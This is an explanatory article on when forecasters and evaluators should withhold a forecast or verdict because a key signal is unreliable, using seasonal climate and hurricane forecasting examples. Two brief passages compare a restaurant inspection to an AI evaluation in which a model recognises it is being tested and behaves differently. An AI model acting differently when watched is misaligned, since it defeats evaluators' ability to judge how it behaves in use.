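# Abstaining from a forecast or an evaluation when a key signal is unreliable

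## What counts as abstaining from a forecast

Abstaining from a forecast means declining to give an informative prediction because the evidence that would normally support one is too weak or unreliable. A forecaster who abstains may publish only the long-run odds, or no odds at all. Seasonal climate forecasters routinely abstain in public, and much of the vocabulary for abstaining comes from them.

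A signal is a measurement, such as an ocean temperature or a test score, that someone uses to forecast or judge something else. It becomes a predictor once a forecaster gives it a weight in a model. The best-known signal in seasonal forecasting is the El Niño-Southern Oscillation (ENSO), a swing in sea surface temperature and air pressure over the equatorial Pacific. ENSO has a warm phase called El Niño, a cool phase called La Niña, and a neutral state in between.

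### One winter in South Florida

ENSO is the usual signal for winter rain in Florida. NOAA (2012), the US ocean and weather agency, explained in its winter outlook that during El Niño, warm water in the equatorial Pacific shifts the pattern of tropical rainfall, which alters the jet stream and the storms over the Pacific and the United States. Substantial rain in Florida's dry season comes from passing storm systems and stalled fronts, so a winter with more storms is wetter. The National Weather Service's *Central Florida Dry Season Forecast* (2025) describes rainfall as perhaps the clearest case of ENSO's influence on local weather. A National Weather Service comparison of four places in Florida found more rain in El Niño years at all of them.

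Forecasters can commit to a forecast when the Pacific is in one of its two active phases, La Niña or El Niño. During La Niña, the National Weather Service's *South Florida 2025-2026 Winter/Dry Season Outlook* (2025) predicted a warmer and drier season than normal. A year later, a very strong El Niño had replaced La Niña, and the Climate Prediction Center's *Prognostic Discussion for Long-Lead Seasonal Outlooks* (2026) put the odds of an unusually wet season above 70% in parts of northern Florida.

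In December 2019, however, the Pacific was neutral, with about a 70% chance of staying so through the winter, according to the South Florida Water Management District's *Extended Hydrologic Outlook* (2019). The Climate Prediction Center (CPC), the NOAA office that issues the official US seasonal outlooks, therefore had no El Niño or La Niña to guide its December through February outlook for South Florida. It raised the odds of above-normal temperatures but gave equal chances of below-, near- and above-normal rainfall, according to the National Weather Service's summary for the region.

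For temperature, the CPC went ahead without the missing predictor because it had a good substitute. *No ENSO?* (2019), a post on NOAA's climate website about that winter's outlook, explains that the recent trend is a more skilful guide to US temperature than ENSO is. Forecasters compute the trend by comparing the latest 15 winters with a 30-year base period, and Florida had one of the largest warming trends in the country. In neutral years they also rely more on computer models, and most of the models predicted even more warmth than the trend did. The resulting forecast was cautious, with no category given more than a 50% chance anywhere outside Hawaii and western Alaska. It was still a forecast, because someone planning for the winter in Miami could learn from it that warmth was the most likely outcome.

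The CPC had less to rely on for rainfall, because ENSO is a better guide to precipitation than the trend is. It issued equal chances, giving a wet, a near-normal and a dry winter a one-third probability each. It could instead have left South Florida blank on the rainfall map, with a note explaining why. That would have been a "no verdict", an output that explicitly withholds any probability, grade or conclusion.

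Only assigning equal chances or giving no verdict counts as abstaining. Forecasting from the trend is ordinary forecasting with one fewer predictor, so it is less cautious than abstaining and has more content.

The winter did turn out warm. The National Weather Service later noted that rainfall in west-central and southwest Florida ranged from well below normal to slightly above. One winter's rainfall can't show whether "equal chances" was the right forecast, because any outcome is compatible with odds of one third each.

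### Equal chances is still a forecast

The thirds come from climatology, the long-run frequencies of the outcomes, which forecasters use when they have no better information. As *How to Read the 3-class Three-Month Outlook maps* explains, the Climate Prediction Center sorts 30 years of observations for one place and season. The ten driest define "below normal", the ten wettest "above normal", and the ten between them "near normal". A forecaster who sees a modest tilt toward a wet season might then give 40% to above normal, leave near normal at 33.33% and cut below normal to 26.67%. If the forecaster sees no tilt, all three stay at 33.33%.

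As *No ENSO?* points out, this gives the near-normal category no higher probability than the other two. It is therefore not a forecast of an ordinary season, though people easily misread it as one.

What equal chances does assert is that the old frequencies still hold. Mason (2011), in *Seasonal and longer-range forecasts*, a chapter on how to check such forecasts against events, calls climatological probabilities an explicit indication that each outcome is as likely as it was over the reference period. He separates them from areas of "no-forecast", where the forecaster makes no statement about whether the odds have changed. One of the maps he reproduces, a rainfall forecast for Asia from the International Research Institute for Climate and Society, has both. White land areas carry climatological probabilities. Other areas carry a D, for dry-season masking. (Where hardly any rain falls in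 a normal season, the boundaries between the three categories lie so close together that odds on them would mean little.)

Anyone can score an equal-chances forecast because it consists of numbers. One common method adds up the squared differences between the forecast probabilities and the result, counting 1 for the category that occurred and 0 for the others, so a lower score is better. Equal chances gets 4/9 + 1/9 + 1/9, or 2/3, whatever the weather does. The forecast with 40% on a wet season does better than that if the season is wet (about 0.54) and worse if it is dry (about 0.81). A forecaster who gives no verdict gets no score. Mason reports that verification analyses usually include climatological forecasts and exclude no-forecasts, so the choice between the two changes the forecaster's record as well as the map, and scoring them fairly is a separate problem.

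A forecast's skill is how much better it scores than a stated reference, often climatology, as in the Climate Prediction Center's *Skill Score Explanation* (2003). Against climatology, an equal-chances forecast has zero skill by construction, which is a fair reason to class it as abstention even though it is a complete set of probabilities. A user who already knows the local record learns only that the forecaster found no reason to depart from it.

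There is a reasonable argument for still issuing a forecast of climatological probabilities. Van den Dool, of the Climate Prediction Center (CPC), writes in *Notes About CPC Seasonal Prediction* (2012) that when skill is low, the forecast should move toward the climatological distribution, because that minimises the expected error in the probabilities. A forecaster who has no usable information but departs from the climatological probabilities will, on average, score worse than one who issues them unchanged.

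The argument holds only if climatology describes the present well, and sometimes it doesn't. Suppose the CPC had issued equal chances for Florida's temperature too in 2019 because ENSO was neutral. It would have been asserting that a winter in the warmest third of the 1981–2010 record was no more likely than one in the coldest third, even though recent winters there had been well above the average for that period. Equal chances is a claim about the world, and it can be false. A forecaster who has lost a signal, has nothing better to offer and is unwilling to make that claim should give no verdict.

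Labels have not helped distinguish the two. According to van den Dool, the US weather service has at various times marked its equal-chances areas I ("indeterminate"), CP or CL (both "climatological probabilities") and EC ("equal chances"). The forecast was the same each time, with no shift from climatology. Yet a reader who sees "indeterminate" on a map could reasonably conclude that the forecasters had declined to give odds.

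### Four ways a signal can fail

Mason gives two reasons for a climatological forecast. The forecasting system may have no skill for that region and season in general, or it may have skill but detect no signal for the particular season ahead. Telling these apart requires a track record, and when Mason wrote, very few operational seasonal forecasting systems had more than about two decades of forecasts. Forecasters therefore make hindcasts, which are forecasts produced after the event, to build or test a model on a larger sample.

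In hindcasts, it is hard to keep knowledge of what happened from leaking into the model, and the leak inflates the apparent skill. Even without a leak, the apparent skill can depend on just a few years. Mason compares a model's January–March rainfall for Kalbarri, in Western Australia, with the observations for 1971–2000. The correlation is about 0.39, which looks useful for a seasonal forecast, but it drops to 0.08 when the three wettest years are left out.

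The Climate Prediction Center's *Prognostic Discussion for Long-Lead Seasonal Outlooks* (March 2025) uses "equal chances" for areas where the forecast tools disagree considerably or have shown little skill in the past, and for areas where climate signals are weak. The published map does not show which of these reasons applies. The reason matters to someone deciding whether to abstain, though, because four conditions in particular call for different responses.

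**The signal is measured well but barely narrows the forecast.** In 2019 the Pacific was neutral, and nobody doubted the ocean temperatures. But the University of Arizona (2019) observed that neutral winters in the US Southwest have included some of the wettest and some of the driest, so knowing that the Pacific is neutral doesn't help much. A strong signal can also be uninformative for a particular question. In October 2026, despite one of the strongest El Niños on record, the Climate Prediction Center gave equal chances for temperature in the Southwest, because past strong El Niños and the current forecast tools both pointed to widely varying outcomes. In such cases the signal has no fault to fix, so the forecaster looks for other predictors and, if there are none, is justified in issuing equal chances.

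**The signal is measured badly.** If the instruments in the central Pacific all read half a degree too cold, average ocean temperatures would appear to be at the usual threshold for La Niña, and a Florida forecaster would predict a dry winter for no reason. The Melbourne office of the National Weather Service feeds observed and forecast values of two Pacific temperature indices into regression equations, and it cautions that their accuracy affects the accuracy of its seasonal forecast. The forecast values are more prone to error. In 2012 forecasters had expected El Niño to be in place by October, but the warming stalled in September, and NOAA called the winter outlook one of the most challenging in recent years. Herring (2012) reported in *Updating the U.S. Winter Outlook for 2012-13* that by mid-November El Niño looked unlikely and the areas where the outlook strongly favored one outcome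 had shrunk. The link between ocean temperatures and rain still holds when the signal is measured badly, so better data would restore the forecast. Until then, the forecaster can give the signal less weight without discarding it.

**The link between the signal and the outcome has changed.** A Pacific temperature that used to indicate a wet Florida winter might no longer do so if the background climate shifted. The CPC considered a mild version of this problem in October 2026. The very strong El Niños of 1997–98 and 2015–16 both occurred in the positive phase of the Pacific Decadal Oscillation, a slower swing in North Pacific temperatures, but the 2026 event was developing in the negative phase. The forecasters acknowledged that the effect was hard to determine, judged that it might be minimal in such a strong event, and kept El Niño as the main basis of the outlook. They had a reason to doubt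 the link, but far from enough evidence to show that it had changed. Where a link has changed, more accurate temperature readings don't help, and hindcasts may mislead because they test the model on years when the old relationship held. Climatology may be out of date for the same reason, which strengthens the case for giving no verdict rather than forecasting equal chances.

**The thing being judged can influence the signal.** A restaurant that knows the date of its hygiene inspection can scrub the kitchen the night before, and the inspector's score will then describe an unusual day. Climate forecasting doesn't have this problem, because the Pacific can't change its behavior to influence a forecast. The error in the inspection score favors the restaurant, so averaging ten announced inspections would not remove it. The long-run pass rate isn't a safe fallback either if earlier inspections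 were also announced. The inspector needs a measurement that the restaurant cannot anticipate, or must say that the result supports no conclusion about ordinary days.

The same question arises in evaluations of AI systems, where a test score is a signal of how a system will behave in use. If a model recognises that it is being tested (evaluation awareness), it may behave differently than it would in use, and the evaluator has to decide whether the score still supports a verdict.

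More than one condition can hold in a single forecast. In March 2025 the Climate Prediction Center issued equal chances for spring temperature from the Pacific Northwest to the northern Plains. Its models and the dry, snow-free ground pointed to warmth. A fading La Niña, a recent disruption of the polar stratosphere and, in the northern Plains, a cooling trend in April temperatures pointed the other way. This evidence roughly cancels out. But the forecasters also thought the models' odds of warmth were "considerably overdone" in that region, possibly because of a substantial warm bias, which would make the models a faulty instrument. An agency can estimate a bias and remove it, and the corrected models might then support a different forecast. If the evidence really is balanced, no correction will help, and the agency should issue equal chances.

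## How to tell that a signal has become unreliable

A run of bad forecasts can come from a faulty instrument, a change in the relationship between the signal and the outcome, a relationship that never existed, or bad luck. To help tell these apart, a forecaster can check for changes in instruments or reporting, compare skill in real-time forecasts with skill in hindcasts, track skill over a moving window of years, see whether independent signals agree, and look for a physical or institutional reason for a change. The check on instruments and reporting comes first because a measurement error can look like any of the other problems.

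### Checking the measurements

A new instrument, a relocated station, a revised archive or a new definition can make a steady relationship appear to shift. The outcome data need the same scrutiny as the signal. In *Qualitative Discussion of Atlantic Basin Seasonal Hurricane Activity for 2012*, Klotzbach and Gray (2011) changed their baseline for a typical Atlantic hurricane season, mainly because better observation now detects more weak storms. The old baseline, the 1950–2000 mean, was 9.6 named storms a year. The new one, the 1981–2010 median, was 12.0, although the figure for major hurricanes fell slightly. Some of the difference comes from using different years and a median instead of a mean. A forecaster who kept predicting ten storms a year might have blamed the predictors for forecasts that were too low partly because storm detection had improved.

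One test is to repeat the analysis with data that someone else compiled. Sharma, Sedani and colleagues (2026), in *Resolving the Paradox of Changing El Niño-Monsoon Relation*, used four rainfall datasets and four sea-temperature datasets to study how ENSO affects the Indian monsoon. The correlations between rainfall and ocean temperatures in the same season were fairly consistent across the rainfall datasets, so a fault in one of those datasets is unlikely to explain why the correlations rose and fell.

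### Colorado State's December forecasts

The Colorado State University team, which included Philip Klotzbach and William Gray, had forecast Atlantic hurricane seasons since 1984. In the early 1990s it added a forecast in early December, six months before the season opens. It stopped issuing numerical forecasts in December in 2011, after 20 years in which they had shown no real-time skill.

The team had tried three statistical schemes. The first relied on rainfall in West Africa and the quasi-biennial oscillation, a regular reversal of the winds high above the equator. The second dropped the African rainfall and gave the wind reversal less weight, and the third used fewer predictors. All three looked good in hindcasts. The table gives correlations with net tropical cyclone activity, an index that combines six measures of a season's storms and averaged 100 over 1950–2000.

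| Scheme | Hindcast result | Real-time result |
|---|---|---|
| First | 1950–1990: explained 40% to 58% of the variance, depending on the storm measure | 1992–2001: no skill |
| Second | 1950–2001: correlation of 0.79 | 2002–2011: correlation of 0.13 |
| Third | 1950–2007: similar to the second scheme | 2008–2011: no skill |

Over all 20 years, the correlation between the December forecasts and the observed activity was 0.04.

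On 30 November 2011, Colorado State University (2011) reported that its forecast from the previous December had correctly predicted an above-average season. A week later, its forecasters Klotzbach and Gray stopped giving numbers in their December forecasts. They were right not to let one success outweigh two decades of misses, since a forecaster with no skill will also predict some active seasons correctly.

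They published four scenarios for 2012 instead of the numbers. The scenarios depended on whether El Niño developed and on the strength of the Atlantic's thermohaline circulation, the large-scale overturning that carries warm water north.

| Scenario | Probability | Cyclone activity index |
|---|---|---|
| Unusually strong circulation, no El Niño | 15% | about 180 |
| Above-average circulation, no El Niño | 45% | about 140 |
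| Above-average circulation, significant El Niño | 30% | about 75 |
| Weaker circulation, significant El Niño | 10% | about 40 |

The 40% chance of El Niño was partly a judgment based on past cases. El Niño had followed similar Pacific conditions in five of 14 years, and back-to-back La Niña winters in four of eight cases.

The team abstained only in part, because a reader can weight the four index values by their probabilities and get about 117, the kind of number the team had just withdrawn. The scenarios are useful because they show how wide the range is and which two conditions to watch, but the team had no record of real-time success with these probabilities either.

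In *Extended Range Forecast for Atlantic Hurricane Activity in 2012*, published the same day, Saunders and Lea (2011) of another group did give a number. They predicted activity about 15% above the long-term norm but warned that the precision of their December outlooks had been low. The meteorologist Jeff Masters preferred Colorado State's qualitative format, which he called a great idea in *CSU and TSR predict above average 2012 Atlantic hurricane season* (2011). Colorado State kept the format the following December, when Klotzbach and Gray (2012), in *Qualitative Discussion of Atlantic Basin Seasonal Hurricane Activity for 2013*, again put off their first numbers until April.

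### Why hindcasts can look too good

Klotzbach and Gray blamed the failure mainly on relationships that had held for decades and then broken down. They admitted they had no good explanation for the first scheme's failure, except that it could not handle the Atlantic's shift to a warmer phase in 1995. But a hindcast can also look skilful when the relationship it relies on never existed.

The cause is screening, or choosing predictors because they correlate strongly with past outcomes. A forecaster has perhaps 50 to 150 years of data and thousands of candidate predictors, since every patch of ocean in every month is one. If each useless predictor has a 5% chance of passing a significance test, the chance that at least one of M independent useless predictors passes is 1 − 0.95^M, which is 40% for 10 predictors and 64% for 20.

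DelSole (2010), in *Pitfalls of Statistical Prediction*, generated 200 series of random numbers and compared each with Indian monsoon rainfall. The best had a correlation of 0.38, about as high as those of many real climate predictors. He then mapped where real ocean temperatures had correlated with monsoon rainfall in 1950–1989 and built a model that used the resulting patterns as two predictors. The model explained 74% of the variance in those years (a correlation of 0.86). In 1990–2006, which he had withheld, the correlation was −0.12.

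Cross-validation is the usual safeguard, but it isn't enough by itself. The forecaster leaves out one year, fits the model to the rest, predicts the omitted year, and repeats this for every year. If the forecaster chose the predictors by looking at all the years, the omitted year has already influenced the choice. A proper check repeats the whole search for predictors each time without the omitted year. DelSole and Tippett (2022), in *Screening*, state the general rule that a hypothesis should be tested only on data that did not suggest it.

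DelSole lists Klotzbach and Gray among the forecasters who use screening. They knew that screening can make a prediction model look better than it is. Gray co-wrote Mielke, Berry and colleagues (1996), *Artificial Skill and Validation in Meteorological Forecasting*, a simulation study of how such artificial skill arises. The first December scheme's hindcasts were also cross-validated, as Klotzbach and Gray (2004) note in their history of the scheme.

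The failures point toward screening, because three schemes in a row did well up to the end of the data used to build them and poorly afterwards. Screening would produce this pattern every time, whereas the other explanation requires nature to have changed at about the right time for each scheme. But the same team's June and August forecasts did show real-time skill, so screening can't be the full explanation. December forecasts are also harder for a physical reason, since El Niño strongly affects the hurricane season and no model had shown skill at predicting it nine to 12 months ahead.

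Withdrawing the numbers is justified whether a real link broke or the apparent link was always a coincidence. What to do next depends on which it was, because only a real link could recover.

### Testing whether a correlation has fallen

Once a signal has a real-time record, the forecaster can recompute its correlation with the outcome over a moving window, such as the latest 20 years. Suppose the correlation was 0.5 in one 20-year period and 0.2 in the next. The share of variance the signal explains has dropped from 25% to 4%, so the signal appears to have lost most of its explanatory power.

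The standard test uses Fisher's transformation, which converts a correlation r into z = ½ ln[(1 + r)/(1 − r)]. The sampling error of z depends almost entirely on the number of years n, and its standard error is 1/√(n − 3). The test takes three steps:

1. Transform the two correlations. Here 0.5 becomes 0.549 and 0.2 becomes 0.203, a difference of 0.347 before rounding.
2. Find the standard error of the difference, √(1/17 + 1/17) = 0.343.
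3. Divide the difference by its standard error. The ratio is 1.01, which gives a two-sided p-value of about 0.31.

If the true correlation had not changed, chance would still produce a gap at least as large as the one between 0.5 and 0.2 in about three out of ten comparisons of two 20-year periods. The forecaster therefore has little evidence of either change or stability. If the true correlation had fallen from 0.5 to 0.2, a test at the 5% level on two 20-year periods would detect the fall only about 17% of the time. For an 80% chance of detecting it, the forecaster would need about 134 years in each period. Even if the correlation had fallen to zero, the test on two 20-year periods would detect the change only about 36% of the time.

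These figures assume that the years are independent and that the forecaster fixed the dividing year in advance. In practice, people usually notice a dip first and then place the break where it looks largest, which makes the p-value too small. Moving windows can also mislead, because successive 20-year windows share 19 years, so ten low values in a row are far from ten separate pieces of evidence. *A Sequential Method of Detecting Abrupt Changes in the Correlation Coefficient* (Rodionov, 2015) offers a test that handles breaks at unknown dates and can flag a possible shift in real time, though it still needs enough years of data after the break.

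The comparison was easier for Colorado State because its gap was so large. Fisher's test comparing the second scheme's correlation of 0.79 over 52 hindcast years with its 0.13 over ten real-time years gives a p-value of about 0.02. This is good evidence that the hindcasts were a poor guide to real forecasts, though it can't show whether the link broke or screening had inflated the 0.79. The December forecasts may still have had some value, because with 20 years of data, a measured correlation of 0.04 is compatible with a true one anywhere from about −0.41 to 0.47.

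### The dispute over El Niño and the Indian monsoon

The Indian summer monsoon tends to be weak in El Niño years, so rainfall and Pacific temperature are negatively correlated. *On the weakening relationship between the Indian monsoon and ENSO* (Krishna Kumar, Rajagopalan and Cane, 1999) examined 140 years of records and concluded that this relationship had broken down in recent decades. The 1997 monsoon seemed to fit this conclusion, because India had near-normal rain during a strong El Niño and the seasonal forecast was badly wrong.

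Gershunov and co-authors replied in 2001 that the change could be due to chance. The correlation had risen and fallen since the late 1800s, but by less than they would have expected from two series of random noise.

Cash, Barimalala and colleagues (2016), in *Sampling variability and the changing ENSO–monsoon relationship*, tested the chance explanation with a seasonal forecasting model. For each year from 1980 to 2011, they had 51 simulations that started from almost the same ocean and atmosphere. They built 10,000 artificial 32-year records by picking one simulation at random for each year. The ENSO–monsoon correlation ranged from −0.73 to 0.47 across these records, and because they all shared the same background climate, the differences had to come from sampling.

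In the real record, the 32-year correlation weakened from about −0.6 in the mid-twentieth century to about −0.2, a change of 0.4. In the simulations, 10% of randomly chosen pairs of records differed by that much. Fisher's test on the same two correlations gives a p-value of about 0.06. Both figures probably overstate the evidence for a real change, because 0.4 was the largest shift in a century of data, and the largest of several shifts is more likely to be big by chance. On the other hand, the study's model had biases in rainfall, and Cash and colleagues say their method cannot rule out a contribution from climate change.

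There is also a conceptual objection to reading much into correlations over moving windows. *Reconsidering the relationship of the El Niño–Southern Oscillation and the Indian monsoon* (2018) treats the true correlation as a property of the whole range of weather that a given climate allows. On that definition, the correlation can change only if something outside the climate system, such as greenhouse gases, changes the climate. Fluctuations without such a cause come from sampling too few years. They still matter to a forecaster, who has to forecast the particular years that occur, but a low correlation in one window is weak evidence about the next.

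Later data favour keeping the signal, since a forecaster who dropped ENSO in 1999 would have done so just as its link with the monsoon was starting to recover. *Relationship between El Nino Southern Oscillation and Indian summer monsoon rainfall*, a news summary from ENN, reports that a study led by Huang Ping of the Chinese Academy of Sciences found the relationship had been recovering since about 1999–2000. Sharma and colleagues also describe a modest strengthening after 2000 and note that the earlier decline looks weaker with improved ocean temperature data.

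Sharma and colleagues go further and claim that the link never varied. They built a new index from the depth of the 20°C layer across the tropical oceans, and it has a stable correlation of about 0.85 with monsoon rainfall 18 months later. That claim needs caution because they chose which parts of the ocean to count by correlating each with rainfall over 1875–2010, which is close to the method that gave DelSole 0.86 and then −0.12. Their much longer record makes coincidence less likely, and they also found a connection at 16 to 18 months with a second index built without using rainfall. They cite a correlation of 0.65 over 44 years of forecasts that they call independent. That is more encouraging than the 0.85, but the Colorado State case is a good reason to wait for real-time results.

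### Independent signals and a reason for the change

When a correlation is ambiguous, a second signal can help if it is independent of the first. *Epochal changes in Indian monsoon-ENSO precursors* (Krishna Kumar, Kleeman and colleagues, 1999) found that various early indicators of the monsoon worked only when they were correlated with ENSO. That correlation held in 1951–1990, but not in 1911–1950 or the 1990s. A forecaster in the 1980s who treated the indicators' agreement with ENSO as extra confirmation would have been counting much the same evidence several times. Their joint failure in the 1990s wasn't independent confirmation of a general breakdown either.

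A better check is to measure the same relationship in different ways. Sharma and colleagues cite work that used the volume of warm water in the Pacific instead of surface temperature and found a smaller decline in the correlation with monsoon rainfall. Another study they cite used a temperature-based index of the monsoon instead of rainfall and found that the link with ENSO had strengthened in recent decades. If the Pacific had lost its influence over the monsoon, these measures should show a similar decline.

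The last check is to look for a cause. Krishna Kumar, Rajagopalan and Cane proposed that El Niño's effect on the tropical air circulation had shifted southeast, away from India. The IPCC (2007) describes another proposal, in which a warmer Eurasian continent draws in enough rain to offset El Niño, but adds that some climate models produce decade-long swings in the link without any effect from global warming. Other researchers have pointed to the North Pacific, the tropical South Atlantic, the Indian Ocean and the jet stream over the North Atlantic.

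A forecaster who sees so many explanations for a change that may have been chance should be suspicious of any explanation found afterwards. A proposed cause deserves more weight if it correctly predicts something new. For example, if warming had weakened the link, the simplest expectation is that further warming would weaken it more. The link instead recovered after 2000, which counts against warming as the cause.

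Knowing how a signal was compromised can be much more decisive than statistical evidence. If a city starts announcing its restaurant inspections in advance, an evaluator can conclude that a high score means less than it did, without decades of scores to compare. The same is true of an AI test whose answers have leaked to the developers. In such cases, the forecaster or evaluator can act before the statistics show a problem.

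### Dropping a good signal or keeping a dead one

Because the statistics are so often inconclusive, the forecaster has to weigh two possible mistakes. One is to drop a good signal after a run of bad luck, as forecasters could have done after the 1997 monsoon. In the simulations by Cash and colleagues, the average forecast for that year was a drought, but several individual runs had at least as much rain as actually fell. The ENSO signal could therefore have been sound and the outcome merely unlikely.

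The other mistake is to keep using a signal that no longer predicts the outcome, which can do just as much harm. Suppose a forecaster measures the signal and the outcome in standard deviations from their averages and predicts half the signal's value, which is the right weight for a correlation of 0.5. If the correlation is still 0.5, the average squared error is 25% lower than with climatology. If the correlation has fallen to zero, the error is 25% higher, because the signal now only adds noise to the forecast. The forecast and climatology have the same error at a true correlation of 0.25. At 0.2 the signal still contains some information, but climatology is slightly more accurate than a forecast that keeps the old weight.

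When dropping a reliable signal and keeping an unreliable one are about equally harmful, it makes little sense to keep a signal until a test for unreliability is significant at the 5% level. That rule protects well against the first mistake but poorly against the second. It is better to estimate the probability that the signal is still reliable, which depends on what the forecaster had reason to believe beforehand.

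Suppose a signal had a known correlation of 0.5 in the past but only 0.2 over the latest 20 years. That result is about twice as likely if the link has disappeared as if it is unchanged. Considering only those two possibilities, a forecaster who had put the chance that the link had disappeared at 10% should raise it to about 18%, and one who had started at 50% should raise it to about 66%. For the link between ENSO and the monsoon, the starting estimate should be near 10%, because the link has a long record and a plausible mechanism. For a predictor that was found by screening and has never worked in real time, it should be 50% or higher.

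Forecasters can also keep collecting evidence after they stop publishing. Klotzbach and Gray said they would bring back the December numbers if the potential for skill looked good, but they set no threshold. One way to set one is to keep computing the withdrawn forecast privately and compare it with climatology each year. DelSole and Tippett (2016) suggest plotting such comparisons as a walk that steps up when one forecast beats the other and down when it loses. If the two were equally good, each step would be like a coin toss, so the withdrawn forecast would have to beat climatology in at least 15 years out of 20 to pass a two-sided test at the 5% level.

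## Choosing between reweighting, replacing and dropping a predictor

A forecaster who doubts a predictor can give it less weight, substitute another signal or forecast without it. Decision theory favours keeping the predictor. In 1967 I. J. Good proved that someone who can look at free evidence before deciding never expects to do worse by looking, provided they know how the evidence bears on the outcome. Frank Ramsey had reached the same result in an unpublished note, and Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, finds another forerunner in a 1931 paper by Hosiasson.

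Suppose a Florida grower must decide before winter whether to rent irrigation equipment for $4,000. Without it, a dry winter destroys $9,000 of crops. One winter in three is dry, so going without costs $3,000 on average, which is less than renting. Now suppose the grower can check for free whether it is a La Niña year. In this invented climate, half of all years are La Niña years, and half of those have dry winters. In the other years, only one winter in six is dry. After a La Niña reading, the grower should rent, because $4,000 is less than the expected loss of $4,500. In other years, the grower goes without and expects to lose $1,500. The average cost falls to $2,750.

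If the link were weaker, the reading might never change the decision, and the average cost would stay at $3,000. It could not rise, because the grower is always free to do what they would have done without looking. For actions *a*, possible readings *e* and expected utility *U*, Good's inequality is:

Σ P(e) · max U(a | e) ≥ max Σ P(e) · U(a | e)

On the left the grower picks the best action for each reading, and on the right one action for all of them.

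But if the instrument has broken and its readings are unrelated to rain, a grower who still trusts them rents in half of all years for no benefit. The average cost is then $3,500, which is more than if the grower had never looked at the readings.

Dropping a predictor therefore needs a reason, and uncertainty about a reading isn't enough. *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics* (Graves, 2022) extends Good's theorem to people who update on evidence they are unsure of. A better reason is that the forecaster cannot say how unreliable the signal is. *Can free evidence be bad?* shows that the theorem does not extend to people with imprecise beliefs, at least under the plausible decision theories it considers. Another reason is that using the signal has a drawback of its own. Wheeler describes the supposed exceptions to Good's principle as cases in which learning has a hidden drawback.

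A third reason to drop a predictor is that people may manipulate it. Good's proof assumes that looking at the evidence does not change the facts the decision depends on. According to *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, the conclusion is false without such assumptions. For example, a restaurant scrubs harder for an announced inspection the more the inspector relies on the score. An inspector who promises to ignore announced visits might therefore learn more from the remaining evidence.

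### How much weight a noisy signal deserves

When a forecaster can estimate the error in a signal, a short calculation gives the right weight. If the signal and the outcome are both scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1, the best forecast from a perfectly measured signal is *b* times its value. The forecaster instead sees the signal plus a random error with variance *v*, unrelated to the signal or the outcome, and forecasts *w* times the observed value.

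The outcome contributes 1 to the mean squared error. The covariance between the measured signal and the outcome is still *b*, because the random error adds nothing to it, so the forecast removes 2*wb*. But the measured signal has a variance of 1 + *v*, so the forecast also adds *w*²(1 + *v*):

mean squared error = 1 − 2wb + w²(1 + v)

Setting the derivative with respect to *w* to zero gives the best weight, *b*/(1 + *v*). This is *b* times the reliability ratio, 1/(1 + *v*), which is the share of the measured signal's variance that is real variation and not measurement error.

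Dropping the predictor means setting *w* to zero and forecasting climatology, which has an error of 1. For positive *b*, using the predictor reduces the error only if *w* is between zero and 2*b*/(1 + *v*), which is twice the best weight. At the best weight, the error is 1 − *b*²/(1 + *v*), which is below 1 however large *v* becomes. This is Good's theorem again, in terms of squared error.

The table works through *b* = 0.6. Errors below 1 beat climatology.

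| Noise variance | Reliability ratio | Error at old weight 0.6 | Error at weight 0.3 | Error at best weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 (weight 0.6) |
| 1 | 1/2 | 1.00 | 0.82 | 0.82 (weight 0.3) |
| 2 | 1/3 | 1.36 | 0.91 | 0.88 (weight 0.2) |
| 5 | 1/6 | 2.44 | 1.18 | 0.94 (weight 0.1) |

When the noise variance is 1, a forecaster who keeps the old weight does no better than climatology, while halving the weight cuts the error to 0.82. At a noise variance of 2, the old weight is much worse than climatology, but half of it still beats climatology, even though the best weight is lower still. So roughly downweighting a predictor is often better than dropping it, even without a precise estimate of the noise. Halving the original weight beats climatology as long as the reliability ratio is above one quarter, which it isn't in the last row.

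One way to estimate the reliability ratio is to correlate the readings of two instruments that measure the same thing. The correlation equals the ratio if the instruments' errors are independent and equally large.

A forecaster can easily correct for noise twice. A regression fitted to noisy measurements already gives the predictor a smaller weight. Cutting the weight further makes sense only if the signal has become noisier since the model was fitted, or if the model was fitted to cleaned-up historical data and now runs on noisier real-time readings.

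The same formula applies when the forecaster is unsure whether the link still exists, but with *b* replaced by its average over the possibilities. For a well-measured signal with a past correlation of 0.5 and an 18% chance that the link has disappeared, the best weight is 0.82 × 0.5, or 0.41. The expected error is then about 0.83, and keeping the old weight of 0.5 would raise it only to 0.84. If the chance that the link has disappeared is 66%, the best weight is 0.17. The old weight would then give an error of 1.08, worse than climatology, but even the best weight reduces climatology's error by only 3%, which may not justify maintaining the predictor.

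### When dropping is the better choice

The rule assumes that the forecaster knows the sign of the link. If a high reading might now mean either more rain or less, any weight other than zero could make the forecast worse than climatology. A small weight may still be worth using if the forecaster can average over the possibilities. Otherwise, a forecaster who wants a guarantee of doing no worse than climatology should drop the predictor.

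The derivation also treats the error as random, which it would not be if the dirtiest kitchens got the most thorough cleaning before an inspection. That cleaning would reduce the differences the inspector wants to measure. If it removes them completely, the covariance between the score and ordinary hygiene is zero, and so is the best weight. If dirty restaurants overcompensate, a high score indicates worse ordinary hygiene. A smaller positive weight then reduces the harm but cannot make the score useful.

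Even a signal whose errors are purely random can be too weak to keep, because forecasters have to estimate its weight from limited data. In an ordinary regression with one normally distributed predictor and *n* years of data, including the predictor lowers the expected error only if its true correlation with the outcome exceeds 1/√(*n* − 2). That threshold is about 0.24 for 20 years and 0.17 for 38. The threshold applies to the signal as measured, and random measurement error lowers that signal's correlation with the outcome.

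The error from estimating weights grows quickly as forecasters add predictors. With 38 years of data, estimating the weights of 16 predictors raises the expected squared error by about 85% over that of a forecast that uses the true weights, compared with about 32% for eight predictors. Dropping eight of the 16 can therefore improve the forecast even if those eight contain a little information. Forecasters can instead shrink all the weights toward zero, which avoids having to either keep or drop each predictor entirely.

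### India's monsoon models after 2002

The India Meteorological Department (IMD) faced this choice with a model that used 16 predictors of the June–September monsoon. According to *Updated operational models for long-range forecasts of Indian summer monsoon rainfall*, the department's forecasts of the rainfall category were right in all 11 years from 1989 to 1999, but its numerical forecasts missed by more than the model's stated error of 4%, particularly from 1996 to 1999. The IMD first tried replacing four predictors whose relationship with the monsoon had weakened.

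The model's category forecasts were all correct, but India had no drought in those years, so a forecaster who predicted a normal monsoon every time would have done nearly as well. In operational use, the model's numerical forecasts had a larger average error than climatology.

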